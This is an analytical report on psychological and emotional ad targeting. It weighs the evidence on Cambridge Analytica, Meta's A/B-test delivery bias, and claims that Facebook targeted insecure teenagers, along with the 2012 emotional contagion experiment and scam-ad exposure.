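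The objection therefore succeeds against the strongest reading of the paper, that people bought more because the words suited their personalities. It is a much weaker objection to the practical claim that an advertiser who pairs certain Likes with certain ads can get more sales for the same money, since the advertiser benefits whether the extra sales came from the wording or from how the ads were delivered. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) makes the same distinction in its advice to companies. Those that only want to predict which ad will do best on the same platform, with the same settings, can keep using the platform's tests.

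### Divergent delivery in practice

When Eckles and colleagues wrote, nobody had documented a platform sending different ads to different kinds of people during a supposedly randomised test. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) documented this in a recruitment campaign for the City of Detroit. An A/B test compares two versions of something by randomly dividing people between them. On an ad platform, random assignment decides only which ad a user is eligible to see, and the delivery algorithm then chooses which eligible users see it.

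Braun and Schwartz illustrate the problem with a landscaper who wants to know whether to advertise beautiful gardens or environmentally friendly ones. Suppose the beauty ad works better for everyone, getting a response from 5% of nature lovers and 2% of craft enthusiasts, compared with 4% and 1% for the environmental ad. Suppose also that the algorithm shows the environmental ad mostly to nature lovers, who make up 80% of the people who see it but only 20% of those who see the beauty ad. If the rest are craft enthusiasts, the test will wrongly favor the environmental ad, which gets an overall response rate of 3.4%, compared with 2.6% for the beauty ad.

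- Beauty ad: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 2% = 2.6%
- Environmental ad: 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 1% = 3.4%

The landscaper would conclude that the environmental ad is better, although it does worse by one percentage point with each group. Braun and Schwartz measure divergence with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a person shown one ad belongs to a given group, divided by the same odds for the other ad. A ratio of 1 means both ads reached the same mix of people. In the landscaper's test, the odds that a viewer is a nature lover are 4 for one ad and 0.25 for the other, so the ratio is 16.

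In 2018 the researchers tested 14 Facebook and Instagram ads to help the city of Detroit learn which messages would attract applicants for public service jobs. The ads targeted users aged 18 to 40 within 20 miles of City Hall and reached 96,150 people. Nobody had asked Facebook to treat men and women differently, but women made up 52.2% of those who saw ads for a domestic violence officer and 47.4% of those who saw ads for a patrol officer. The domestic violence officer ads mostly pictured women, while the patrol officer ads had a man in the foreground.

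These figures give an odds ratio of only about 1.2, far too small to reverse a result as the landscaper's did. But sex is one of the few characteristics Facebook reports to advertisers. Braun and Schwartz argue that the algorithm relies more on information advertisers never see, so a test could be perfectly balanced by age and sex and still compare different kinds of people.

The obvious remedies do not work well. Adding a group that sees an unrelated public service ad doesn't help, because the algorithm selects an audience for that ad too. In Detroit, women made up 57.0% of the audience for a public service ad about school attendance and 50.8% of the audience for one about a youth sports league. Withholding each ad from a random part of its own audience gives a fair estimate of that ad's effect, but the estimates for the two ads still come from different audiences. A platform could force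 both ads to reach the same mix of people, but it would earn less from the test because it could no longer show each ad to the users most likely to respond.

### Meta's own tests

Burtch and colleagues measured the problem across far more tests than outsiders can see. Three of the five authors are Meta employees who own shares in the company, and Burtch works there part-time. The fifth author, Brett Gordon of Northwestern University, was one of the three critics of Matz and colleagues' experiments. Meta benefits if advertisers trust its tools, but only people with access to its data could have done this study.

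They compared A/B tests with Lift tests, in which Meta randomly assigns some users to a control group that can't see the ad. The auction runs as usual for the control group, but if the ad wins, the system shows the runner-up instead. Because both groups go through the same selection, the difference between them measures the ad's effect on the people Meta chose for it.

The researchers checked whether groups in the same test differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations on each of 86 characteristics. In an audience split evenly between men and women, that threshold would be a difference of about 10 percentage points in the share of women, so the gap between the two police ads in Detroit would have fallen below it. Across 3,204 Lift tests, 0.16% of the differences exceeded the threshold, compared with 22% across 181,890 A/B tests.

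Some of those A/B tests deliberately compared different audiences or budgets, which would produce differences even without the algorithm. Burtch and colleagues therefore looked separately at 46,912 tests in which the objective, audience, budget and bidding were the same. The share of differences still above the threshold was 14% when advertisers sought purchases or other conversions, 29% when they sought website traffic, and 5% when they sought only to make people aware of a product. Awareness campaigns direct the system to reach many different people, with less emphasis on finding likely buyers.

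Braun and Schwartz consider it impossible to isolate the effect of an ad's content with these tools. Burtch and colleagues disagree, and recommend campaigns that aim for reach, with identical settings, manually chosen placements and about one showing per person. They found little or no imbalance in tests that came close to this design. But only three of the 181,890 tests met their strictest criteria, and they had to search two years of records to find 17 more. Another test, which Burtch had helped to run, also showed no imbalance. These results are encouraging for researchers planning a new experiment, but they are little help in interpreting existing ones.

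Burtch and colleagues criticise an earlier attempt at a balanced experiment because the researchers let Meta decide where each ad appeared. Instagram and Facebook have different users, so an ad shown mainly on Instagram will reach a different audience from one shown mainly on Facebook. If Facebook chose the placements in the crossword campaign, the ads being compared there could also have reached different audiences.

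### Sorting people without naming a trait

Burtch and colleagues checked 86 characteristics. Fourteen were ordinary facts such as age, sex, language and number of friends. The other 72 were the unnamed numbers in Meta's *user embedding*, a list that summarizes what the company knows about a person's likely response to ads, including the pages they have liked and how often they have clicked on ads.

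An embedding resembles the 100 summary scores that Kosinski and colleagues calculated from people's Likes. Both are short lists of numbers that summarize a huge, mostly empty record, and people who behave alike get similar lists. Kosinski and colleagues used their scores to predict answers to a personality test, whereas Meta's ranking models use the embedding, along with other information, to predict whether someone will click or buy.

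A platform can therefore sort people by how they are likely to respond without estimating their personality. A model trained on past purchases learns whatever behaviour correlates with buying, so there may be no extraversion score for a user to request or a regulator to find. Nobody can tell from the 72 numbers alone whether the system is responding to personality, income, spare time or some trait that has no name.

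In the A/B tests, differences above the threshold were more common among the embedding's numbers (24%) than among the ordinary facts (14%). This supports Braun and Schwartz's warning that a test can look balanced when it isn't. Advertisers can see only age and sex, so Burtch and colleagues suggest a strict check on those two. They acknowledge that passing it does not guarantee balance on anything else.

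Engineers continue to refine these lists. *Async Learned User Embeddings for Ads Delivery Optimization* (2024) describes a system that uses embeddings to find similar users, then considers ads for one person based on what suits the others. In a live experiment, this raised a combined measure of value to advertisers and users by 0.28%. That is a small improvement to a system that already predicted well, but it could be worth a lot of money on a very large platform.

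Embeddings also affect how much an advertiser can gain from psychological profiles, because an advertiser who identifies introverts by their Likes may be giving the platform information it has already used. The profile helps only if it improves the platform's predictions or helps the advertiser write an ad they would not otherwise have written. Matz and colleagues' experiments cannot separate these two effects, because Facebook's delivery system was running throughout.

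### Later evidence

*On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) credits Matz and colleagues with the first experimental test of using indirect signs, such as Likes, to reach people of a particular psychological type. It also notes that it is hard to show that narrowly targeted ads work. Later field evidence has not made up for the weaknesses of the first test.

*Personality-Driven Social Multimedia Content Recommendation* (2022) describes a brand's campaign on Meta that used predicted personality types and other interests to choose its content and audience. App installs rose to about six times their earlier level, but the brand increased its advertising budget in proportion, which could explain the rise on its own. The paper also reports a higher conversion rate, but the brand had changed its content and audience at the same time, so that improvement can't be attributed to personality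 either.

Uneven delivery also remains a problem for researchers outside advertising. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, a 2026 study of video ads shown to people who rarely read the news, found signs that Meta had not distributed the ads at random. Respondents to its final questions were similar in sex across the treatment and control groups but less similar in age. The researchers had only aggregate data, so they could not compare the groups on other characteristics.

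*The (in)effectiveness of psychological targeting* (2025), a meta-analytic review of 41 studies, is the broadest assessment so far. It found that online behaviour predicts only about 5% of the differences in personality between people, and that personality-tailored messages have negligible effects on behaviour. After accounting for flaws in design and evaluation, the review found that the combined effect of inferring personality and tailoring the message was close to zero.

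Explaining 5% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, at which a sender would place 57% of people on the correct side of the average. By the formula used for the charity's two messages, that accuracy improves on random allocation by only about 7% of the difference between a matching and a mismatching message. If that difference is itself negligible, the gain is close to zero. The review does not necessarily contradict the beauty campaign's ratio of 1.54, because an extra 5 purchases per 100,000 people is also negligible by most standards.

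A better field experiment would use the settings that Burtch and colleagues recommend and compare matched ads with the best single ad. If it measured purchases, it would need about 10 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 13.6 and 15.1 purchases per 100,000. That is over six times as many people as saw the matching beauty ads. Measuring something more common, such as clicks, would require far fewer people, but matching had no effect on clicks in the beauty campaign.

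## Investigations of Cambridge Analytica and political profiling

Psychological targeting became widely known through Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for American campaigns from 2014 and collapsed in May 2018. It was the public face of a British company, SCL Elections, and Alexander Nix ran both. Critics have accused the firm of taking data improperly, building personality models from them, using the models to choose messages in real campaigns, and changing votes. Official investigators established the first two claims, but they found only partial evidence that the firm used the models in campaigns and none that can settle whether it changed votes.

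### How a quiz reached millions of people

*Opinion of the Commission*, written by Commissioner Noah Phillips for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in December 2019, found that the firm learned in late 2013 or early 2014 of the Cambridge University research that predicted personality from Facebook Likes. Witnesses told Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), that the firm first approached David Stillwell, who owned the myPersonality app, and that he refused on data protection grounds. Aleksandr Kogan, another Cambridge academic, then offered to do the work with his own app, according to the ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018).

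Kogan's app was valuable because it already existed in April 2014, when Facebook announced that apps would lose access to data about their users' friends but gave existing apps another year. Kogan set up a company, Global Science Research, and turned the app into a paid survey later known as "thisisyourdigitallife".

That summer the survey company Qualtrics recruited Americans in four waves, paying each a few dollars to answer questions and give the app access to their Facebook accounts. At first, half of them refused to give access. The app's operators then added a promise that it would "NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". Phillips found that the app did collect each user's Facebook ID, which links directly to their profile. It also collected the names, birth dates, cities and Likes of the users' friends, who had seen neither the app nor the promise. Friends could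 prevent this only by changing their privacy settings.

Published figures for the number of people affected differ because they count different groups. The app collected data on 250,000 to 270,000 users in the United States and 50 to 65 million of their friends, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint* (2019). Facebook estimated that the app collected data on up to 87 million people worldwide, or nearly 300 for each person who took the survey. Kogan's company passed data on far fewer people, roughly 30 million American voters, to Cambridge Analytica.

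The FTC accepted its staff's account partly because the bankrupt company never contested it, and an uncontested case is weaker evidence than a trial. But the British regulator reached similar conclusions from seized computers, contracts, emails and interviews. It found that nobody had told the app's users or their friends that a political consultancy would receive their data and use it to infer their opinions.

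### The penalties

Facebook received the largest penalty, a $5 billion civil penalty from the FTC for deceiving users about their control over their own information, in violation of a 2012 order. The Information Commissioner's Office fined Facebook £500,000, the most British law then allowed, for giving apps access to users' information without proper consent and failing to check how they used it.

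The British regulator intended to impose a large fine on Cambridge Analytica but decided against it because the company had gone out of business and only its creditors would have paid. The regulator prosecuted SCL Elections for ignoring an order to give David Carroll, an American professor, the data it held on him, and the company was fined £18,000. Nix received a seven-year ban from serving as a company director. He and Kogan also settled with the Federal Trade Commission, which required them to destroy the app's data and any algorithms derived from it. In December 2019 the commission voted 5–0 to order Cambridge Analytica to delete the data too.

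By then copies of the data had spread. Facebook had demanded deletion after press reports in December 2015, and Nix signed a certificate of deletion in April 2017. Employees later told the British regulator that some models built from the data might have survived. These penalties concerned deception, consent, security and company conduct, not the use of psychology to persuade voters. They would have been just as justified if the personality scores had been worthless.

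### What the company had built

Kogan trained a model on the survey-takers, much as the academic researchers had done, and applied it to their friends, for whom he had only Likes. He generally required at least ten Likes to trust a score. That is a low threshold, since the 2013 model was only moderately accurate even with far more Likes per person on average.

Besides the Big Five, the scores covered political orientation, enthusiasm for politics, how often people voted and their views on controversial issues. The two companies matched people to voter records by name, date of birth and location. Their first contract, in June 2014, covered 11 states. A second, in January 2015, added the other 39 states but included fewer personality scores.

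The company's marketing promised "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans". The Information Commissioner's Office's *ICO investigation into use of personal information and political influence* (2020), a closing letter to Parliament, concluded that this may have been an exaggeration. It lists some of what the company held in September 2015:

| Data set | Data points per person | People covered |
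|---|---|---|
| Voter files | about 50 | 160 million |
| Consumer data from Acxiom and Infogroup | about 500 | 160 million |
| Consumer data from DataTrust | 3,000 | 100 million |
| Facebook Likes | 570 | 30 million |
| Psychographic inventories | 10 | 30 million |

Someone who appeared in all five would have had about 4,100 data points, of which ten were psychographic. The list is incomplete, so some people may have had more. The psychographic data covered only about 13% of the 230 million adults in the advertisement. Most of the database was voter and shopping information that any American campaign could buy.

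The regulator's technical staff also tried to reconstruct how the company processed its data. They found mostly free, widely used software and no sign of proprietary technology. The models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but the regulator thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Internal messages showed that employees doubted the predictions and worried about what their bosses were telling the public. These doubts, from people who ran the models, are stronger evidence that the models were weak than the ordinary software, which academic researchers also use.

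### Which campaigns used the profiles

Canadian investigators found the clearest official evidence that the personality scores were used in advertising. AggregateIQ, a small company in British Columbia, built a campaign tool called Ripon for SCL Elections and placed online ads for its clients. Federal and provincial regulators reported in *Joint investigation of AggregateIQ Data Services Ltd* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2019) that the company held personality scores for millions of American voters and knew it was using them.

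Ripon could produce a list of voters with chosen psychological and demographic characteristics. AggregateIQ gave names and email addresses to Facebook, which found the matching accounts and showed them the ads. AggregateIQ could also ask Facebook to find other users who resembled those on the list. Facebook returned only totals, such as the number of clicks, so AggregateIQ could not see who had responded. The work covered several campaigns in the 2014 midterm elections, a political action committee and a presidential primary campaign. The regulators included psychographic profiles in the information used for targeting, but did not identify any ad that went to particular voters because of a trait.

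The best-documented case is a super PAC that John Bolton, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, set up to support Republicans with hawkish views on national security. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. The Federal Election Commission's *First General Counsel's Report*, from December 2018, cites press accounts of six 30-second ads that Cambridge Analytica helped to design. The ad for voters whom the model rated conscientious and agreeable had upbeat music and showed Bolton outdoors on a bright day, talking about a safer America for children. An email quoted in WRAL's *Bolton Was Early Beneficiary of Cambridge Analytica's Facebook Data*, a syndicated *New York Times* story, included a suggested line for Bolton about "ads specifically designed for voters of a certain personality".

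The super PAC disputed part of this. Its director, Sarah Tinsley, swore that another contractor had used Cambridge Analytica's data to see how its messages might suit "certain generic personality types". According to the Federal Election Commission's *Second General Counsel's Report*, the super PAC also denied that the firm had written scripts or supplied lists of voters. The two accounts differ on who made the decisions, but in both, someone judged political messages by the personality types they might appeal to.

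Mark Groombridge, one of the founding staff of Bolton's super PAC, told the Center for Public Integrity in 2018 that Cambridge Analytica's data were "comically bad" and the targeting categories "frankly just sort of silly". The super PAC paid the firm more than $1.1 million. Groombridge thought Bolton kept buying because Robert Mercer, who financed Cambridge Analytica, was also giving the super PAC $5 million. Groombridge had left the super PAC by 2018 and acknowledged that people might suspect him of resentment, but he had complained of "serious credibility problems" in an email in November 2014, more than three years before the scandal.

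Other clients seem to have bought more conventional targeting. In North Carolina, the state Republican Party paid the firm $150,000 and Thom Tillis's Senate campaign paid it $30,000. The firm modelled which voters would support Tillis, how likely they were to vote and which issues concerned them. According to the Federal Election Commission lawyers, this moved the campaigns' messages towards foreign terrorism and away from education policy, which is microtargeting by issue, with no clear role for personality. Tillis's campaign, however, swore that the firm had not developed its messages.

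In the 2016 election, the firm's clients included Ted Cruz's campaign, Donald Trump's campaign and a super PAC called Make America Number 1. Trump's campaign spent nearly $6 million on the firm's services, but that figure does not show whether the work involved personality scores. In 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office said that the firm had used some of Kogan's data to target voters during the presidential campaign. In its 2020 letter, the regulator was more cautious, describing this use as suspected and concluding that the digital evidence could not show whether any specific campaign had used particular data from Kogan. The regulator did find signs that the firm had applied similar personality models to Republican National Committee data.

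The US Federal Election Commission's investigation stalled partly because its lawyers could not get records. They were trying to establish whether Cambridge Analytica's foreign employees had illegally taken part in campaign decisions. They asked the British regulator for the company's files, but it concluded that it had no legal power to share them. Key witnesses did not reply, and for long periods the commission had too few members to issue subpoenas. In August 2021 its lawyers recommended closing the case. The lack of a finding therefore does not clear the firm, and the case would not have tested its psychological methods.

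British investigators found that Cambridge Analytica had no involvement with the official Vote Leave campaign in the 2016 Brexit referendum, although *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* lists the campaign among the firm's clients. They concluded that the firm held early talks with Leave.EU, a separate campaign, and seems to have analysed some membership data from the UK Independence Party. Kogan's data could not have been used in the referendum, because the records he supplied were of American voters. Vote Leave hired AggregateIQ, which divided voters by how persuadable they seemed and used Facebook's standard tools to find people similar to the campaign's supporters.

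### Whether votes changed

Elizabeth Denham, then the UK Information Commissioner, wrote in the 2018 report, "We may never know whether individuals were unknowingly influenced". Investigators with a search warrant can recover contracts, models and emails that show what a company did and often what it hoped to achieve, but these records do not show how the same voters would have behaved without the ads.

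Bolton's super PAC could have tested the ad's effect by taking its list of, say, 200,000 voters it had classed as agreeable and withholding the ad from a random half. It could then have compared turnout between the halves, because American voter files record who voted. Vote choice is secret, so measuring that would have required a survey of both halves. Measuring the gain from personalisation would have required a third group that received a good untailored ad. Neither the British regulator nor the FTC published any such comparison.

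Election results are not good evidence of whether Cambridge Analytica's targeting worked. Tillis won his race in 2014, while Scott Brown, whom Bolton's super PAC supported in New Hampshire, lost. In 2016, Cruz and Trump both bought the firm's services and ran against each other for the same nomination.

In *Disinformation and 'fake news'* (2019), Parliament's Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee concluded that relentless targeting which plays on people's fears and prejudices is more invasive than obviously false information. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* quotes that conclusion but also says Cambridge Analytica's claims were most likely exaggerated. The committee wanted the law to protect inferred data as strongly as personal information, according to the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe (2019). When the closing letter appeared in 2020, Byline Times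 (2020) objected that the press had misreported it as clearing the Leave campaigns of any wrongdoing, even though its scope was limited.

Sceptics cite the firm's ordinary software, its staff's doubts and its inflated sales claims. They are probably right that it had no unusual power over voters, especially since its inferences were no better founded than the academic ones. But the committee's concern about intent remains valid, because a company that sets out to exploit people's fears has done something objectionable even if it is bad at it. Experiments that randomly assign tailored political messages are much better evidence about effects than anything in these files.

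### Discouraging people from voting

Political targeting can also aim to discourage people from voting. In October 2016 a senior official in Trump's campaign told Bloomberg that it had three "voter suppression" operations under way, aimed at idealistic white liberals, young women and African Americans. In 2020 Britain's Channel 4 News reported on a database from that campaign that put about 3.5 million Black Americans in a category labelled "Deterrence". The campaign rejected the report. These segments seem to have been based on race, past voting and predicted support rather than on personality scores, and the "Deterrence" label does not show which ads people saw or whether anyone was dissuaded from voting.

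The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts, pursued a similar aim. In 2019 the US Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that it had targeted African Americans more than any other group. According to American prosecutors, its Instagram account "Woke Blacks" told followers shortly before the 2016 election that they would be better off not voting at all. The agency chose audiences for its paid ads largely by place and interests, using Facebook's standard targeting options. It exploited anger about real grievances, such as police violence, and did not need to estimate people's personality traits to do so.

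Facebook told Congress that the agency had spent about $100,000 on roughly 3,000 ads, and that about 10 million Americans had seen at least one. More than half of the views came after the election. The agency's unpaid posts may have reached 126 million people over two years, but Facebook calculated that they made up about 1 in 23,000 items in users' feeds. These reach figures include people who may have scrolled past a single post.

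The best evidence on effects comes from Twitter, where Eady and colleagues (2023, *Nature Communications*) linked a survey of American users to the posts in their feeds. One per cent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts, and those users were mostly strong Republicans. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. But they did not randomly assign exposure, and their results don't cover Facebook or Instagram, where the Internet Research Agency directed much of its effort at Black voters.

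## Documents and testimony on Facebook's and Instagram's use of emotional states

Cambridge Analytica worked mainly from Likes and voter files. Facebook, renamed Meta in 2021, has people's posts, photos and messages and, more recently, their conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. It could try to infer passing moods as well as lasting traits from this data. Since 2017, critics have accused the company of helping advertisers reach teenagers when they feel bad about themselves. Facebook has acknowledged that it analysed how users express themselves and shared the results with an advertiser. The claim that it sold ads based on teenagers' moods depends mainly on one former executive's testimony.

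### The document from Facebook's Australian office

On 1 May 2017 *The Australian*, a national newspaper, reported on a confidential 23-page document from Facebook's Australian office. According to the newspaper, Facebook had prepared it for one of Australia's four largest banks, using data on 6.4 million young Australians and New Zealanders. About 1.9 million of them were high school students and the rest were university students and young workers, so most were adults.

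Dixit reports in *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers* that a Facebook document described algorithms that analysed what people as young as 14 posted and whom they interacted with. Facebook could use these algorithms to tell when young people felt "worthless", "insecure", "defeated", "anxious", "stressed", "useless" or a "failure". Advertisers could then reach them when they needed "a confidence boost".

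*The Australian* quoted from the document but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot check exactly what Facebook offered the bank. Facebook may have offered to show an ad to a particular 15-year-old on the evening she felt like a failure, or it may only have described how young people's moods tend to change over time. Dixit quotes one finding about the typical week, in which Monday to Thursday is for "building confidence" and the weekend is for "broadcasting achievements".

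Facebook replied almost immediately in *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*, calling the article's premise misleading and stating that it "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state". It said an Australian researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves on Facebook, that the data were anonymous and aggregated, and that the analysis had never been used to target ads. Facebook admitted that the research had not gone through its usual review process and said it was correcting the oversight.

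Aggregated results describe groups, such as all high school students, but an advertiser can still exploit a group's mood if that mood follows a predictable schedule. For example, the bank could have advertised a savings account to every 16-year-old from Monday to Thursday, promising that it would make them feel grown up. This would have exploited an inferred insecurity even though nobody at Facebook knew how any particular teenager felt. It would have contradicted Facebook's assurance that nobody had used the analysis to target ads, but not its statements about its tools and the anonymity of the data. The reply offered no evidence for that assurance.

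The statement about tools was also narrow. It ruled out a setting that lets advertisers select insecure people but did not cover the delivery algorithm, which can exploit patterns in behaviour that no one has labelled as moods.

### Wynn-Williams's testimony

Sarah Wynn-Williams was Facebook's director of global public policy until the company fired her in 2017. On 9 April 2025 she told a US Senate subcommittee under oath that Facebook could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless, helpless or like a failure, and that it shared this information with advertisers. Her best-known example was that if a 13-year-old girl deleted a selfie, Facebook saw it as a good time to sell her a beauty product (Lima-Strong 2025, *Transcript*). She also testified that the company used teenagers' worries about their bodies to target them with weight-loss ads.

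Wynn-Williams (2025) gave more detail in written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*. She described "emotional targeting" as analysing posts (including deleted ones), photos, private conversations and data bought from brokers to understand someone's emotional state. She said Facebook then sold advertisers access to people whose state made them receptive, and that the practice was widespread throughout her years at the company. As support, she cited 2016 marketing research in which Facebook advised brands on how to "tap into emotions", and a patent application on inferring personality. The research is ordinary advice to advertisers, and neither document is evidence that anyone sold ads targeting unhappy teenagers.

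Wynn-Williams worked on policy and did not run the advertising system, but she worked closely with Facebook's top executives and was well placed to hear what they said about teenagers. She recalled a business leader telling her that 13- to 17-year-olds were the most valuable segment of the population and that Facebook should be "trumpeting it from the rooftops". Senator Richard Blumenthal said at the hearing that a document she had supplied showed the advertising division developing tools to target insecure and depressed teenagers. He did not quote from it, so it is unclear whether he meant the Australian document or another.

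She also had reasons both to speak and to stay silent. She had published a memoir the month before and was in a legal dispute with Meta, which had obtained an order stopping her from promoting the book. Her lawyers said Meta was threatening her with a $50,000 penalty for each disparaging remark. She probably believed what she said, since she testified under oath despite that risk, but she could still have been wrong about how the advertising system worked.

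Meta called her claims "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims", according to TechBriefly's *Meta targeted teens with ads based on emotions* (2025). Meta also repeated its 2017 statement and pointed to Instagram's Teen Accounts, which restrict who can contact teenagers and what they see, and give parents more oversight. These protections are irrelevant to the allegation, which concerns how Facebook sold ads in 2017.

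### The internal messages

A week after the hearing, Senate Judiciary Committee Chairman Grassley (2025) questioned whether Meta could rely on its 2017 statement. He quoted messages in which Facebook executives discussed how to respond to *The Australian*. Joel Kaplan, then vice president for global public policy, asked whether they were unable to confirm that "we don't target on the basis of insecurity" or of how someone is feeling. Rob Sherman, then deputy chief privacy officer, answered, "That's correct, unfortunately."

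Sherman may have known that such targeting took place, or he may not have been able to rule it out in a system that finds its own patterns in users' behaviour. Either way, two senior executives seem to have recognised that it was risky to issue a broad denial. Facebook's published statement denied only that the company offered tools for emotional targeting. Grassley said the statement "appears misleading", which seems fair, though it could have been literally true.

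In another exchange, an employee said they had seen "young mothers and their emotional state" on a list of research topics. The employee called this a slippery slope because it involved "some level" of behavioural targeting, which usually means choosing ads based on what people do online. At the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley said the exchange was about a programme to target people in emotional distress, and Wynn-Williams agreed. The quoted messages are evidence of the research topic and the employee's unease about it, but they do not describe such a programme.

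Hawley also said that the targeting must have continued, because later whistleblowers had revealed that Instagram distressed young girls and that Facebook knew. That doesn't establish that advertisers could target the girls who were distressed. Wynn-Williams said only that, to her knowledge, the targeting had not stopped, and she had not worked at the company since 2017.

### The personality patent

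The patent application that Wynn-Williams cited dates from 2016, but Facebook had already obtained a patent with the same inventors and the same title, *Determining User Personality Characteristics From Social Networking System Communications and Characteristics* (Nowak and Eckles, 2014). Facebook had applied for that patent in September 2012, before the best-known academic study of Likes appeared. Dean Eckles, then a Facebook researcher, later criticized Matz and colleagues' advertising experiments.

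Facebook would first survey some users, asking how well pairs of adjectives described their personalities. Software would then count how often these users wrote words in categories such as pronouns and emotion words in their status updates, comments and private messages. It would combine the counts with facts such as age, number of friends, how often they logged in and what share of their friendships they had initiated. A regression would find which of these signals predicted the survey answers, shrinking the weights of unhelpful ones, often to zero. Facebook could then apply the model to users it hadn't surveyed.

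The system would store each person's estimated Big Five traits in their profile and use them to select news stories, ads and suggested actions. Nowak and Eckles proposed that advertisers could use the traits as targeting criteria and that Facebook could change the product shown in an ad to suit the viewer. Facebook would then carry out every step of psychological targeting itself. But the "emotional stability" that the method estimates is a lasting trait, so an advertiser could not have used even a working version to learn that a girl felt bad on a particular evening.

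Companies often patent ideas they never use, and Facebook said in the BBC's *Facebook explored unpicking personalities to target ads* that it had never used the patented method in its products or developed it further. Eckles doubted that psychographic targeting would ever have been effective. The BBC also saw emails from Facebook staff to Cambridge psychologists. In 2011 Eckles wrote that he and his colleagues had been inferring personality traits from language. In 2013 another employee described his group's "similar work", which aimed to improve the product for users and advertisers. The emails show that Facebook staff did this kind of research partly to benefit advertisers, but they do not show that it led to a product.

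| Claim | Type of evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook analysed users' self-expression and shared the results with an advertiser | Documented | Facebook's 2017 reply |
| Research topics at Facebook included young mothers' emotional state | Documented | Internal messages |
| Facebook told advertisers when teenagers felt worthless | Alleged by a named insider | Sworn testimony, which Meta denies |
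| Deleting a selfie could prompt beauty ads | Alleged by a named insider | Sworn testimony, which Meta denies |
| Facebook selected ads using personality scores | Inferred from a capability | The patent, which Facebook says it never used |

### The emotional contagion experiment

Facebook had also tested whether it could affect users' emotions. For a week in January 2012 it altered the News Feed, the stream of friends' posts, for 689,003 people without telling them. Adam Kramer, a data scientist at Facebook, published the results in 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who had worked on the study at Cornell University.

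Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list of positive or negative words. The software then hid some of the positive posts from one group of users and some of the negative posts from another. Each time a user loaded the feed, each post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user's ID number.

Each group had its own control group, from whose feeds the software removed posts at random. The researchers needed two because 46.8% of posts contained positive words and 22.4% contained negative ones, so hiding a tenth of positive posts removed 4.68% of the feed, while hiding a tenth of negative posts removed 2.24%. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least one status update during the week. The table shows how the share of emotional words in those updates changed compared with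 the control groups.

| Change to the feed | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer positive posts | −0.10 pp | +0.04 pp |
| Fewer negative posts | +0.06 pp | −0.07 pp |

The largest of these effects was about 0.02 standard deviations. *Facebook researcher apologizes for toying with users' emotions* (Lorenzetti, 2014) reports Kramer's explanation that people wrote an average of one fewer emotional word per thousand. Someone who posts 200 words a week would write one fewer emotional word every five weeks. The differences were statistically detectable only because the experiment was so large. People who saw fewer positive posts also wrote 3.3% fewer words, a larger effect that might matter more to a company that depends on people posting.

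Kramer and colleagues concluded that emotions spread through the network. They argued that imitation alone could not explain why people who saw fewer negative posts also used more positive words. But people may adjust their tone to match those around them without feeling any different, and the experiment did not ask anyone how they felt. The experiment shows that Facebook could slightly shift the emotional wording of people's posts by changing their feeds. It is not evidence that Facebook could sell more to people who were feeling low, because the software did not take each person's existing mood into account and the study did not test ads.

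The experiment shows that Facebook could already scan posts for emotional words on a huge scale five years before the Australian document, which makes the reported monitoring of teenagers' emotions technically plausible. However, counting words is a crude way to detect a mood, because a student who uses the word "failed" in a post about a bank may feel cheerful.

The lack of consent caused more controversy than the size of the effect. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow US rules on research with human subjects, but was concerned that the company might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out. Kramer apologised and wrote that the benefits of the research might not have justified "all of this anxiety".

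### Scam ads and harmful content

More recent internal documents contain evidence that Meta's systems can find vulnerable people without measuring their emotions. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces a November 2025 Reuters investigation based on these documents. Meta's staff had noted that users who click on a scam ad tend to be shown more of them, because the system tries to match ads to people's interests.

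If a retired man clicks on a fake investment offer, for example, the system may treat the click as interest in investments and show him more such offers. The click alone identifies him as someone who may respond to fraud, so the system does not need to infer that he is lonely, trusting or short of money.

According to the documents, Meta's users saw an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day in late 2024. The company banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, so an advertiser with a 90% chance of being a fraudster could still buy ads. Meta charged these suspected advertisers more. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the documents gave a selective view, that the company fought fraud aggressively, and that in tests, charging suspects more had reduced reports of scams. The investigation shows that personalisation can repeatedly expose people to fraud,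 but not that Meta designed the system to do this.

Reuters had reported a similar pattern in Instagram content the month before. Meta's researchers surveyed 1,149 teenagers and examined what Instagram showed them. For teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, 10.5% of the content they saw involved disordered eating, judgment of bodies or similar themes, compared with 3.3% for the others. The researchers could not tell whether this content made the teenagers feel worse or whether those who already felt bad sought it out. The content was not advertising, but a system that responds to what people look at could produce the pattern in either case.

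### Court cases over minors

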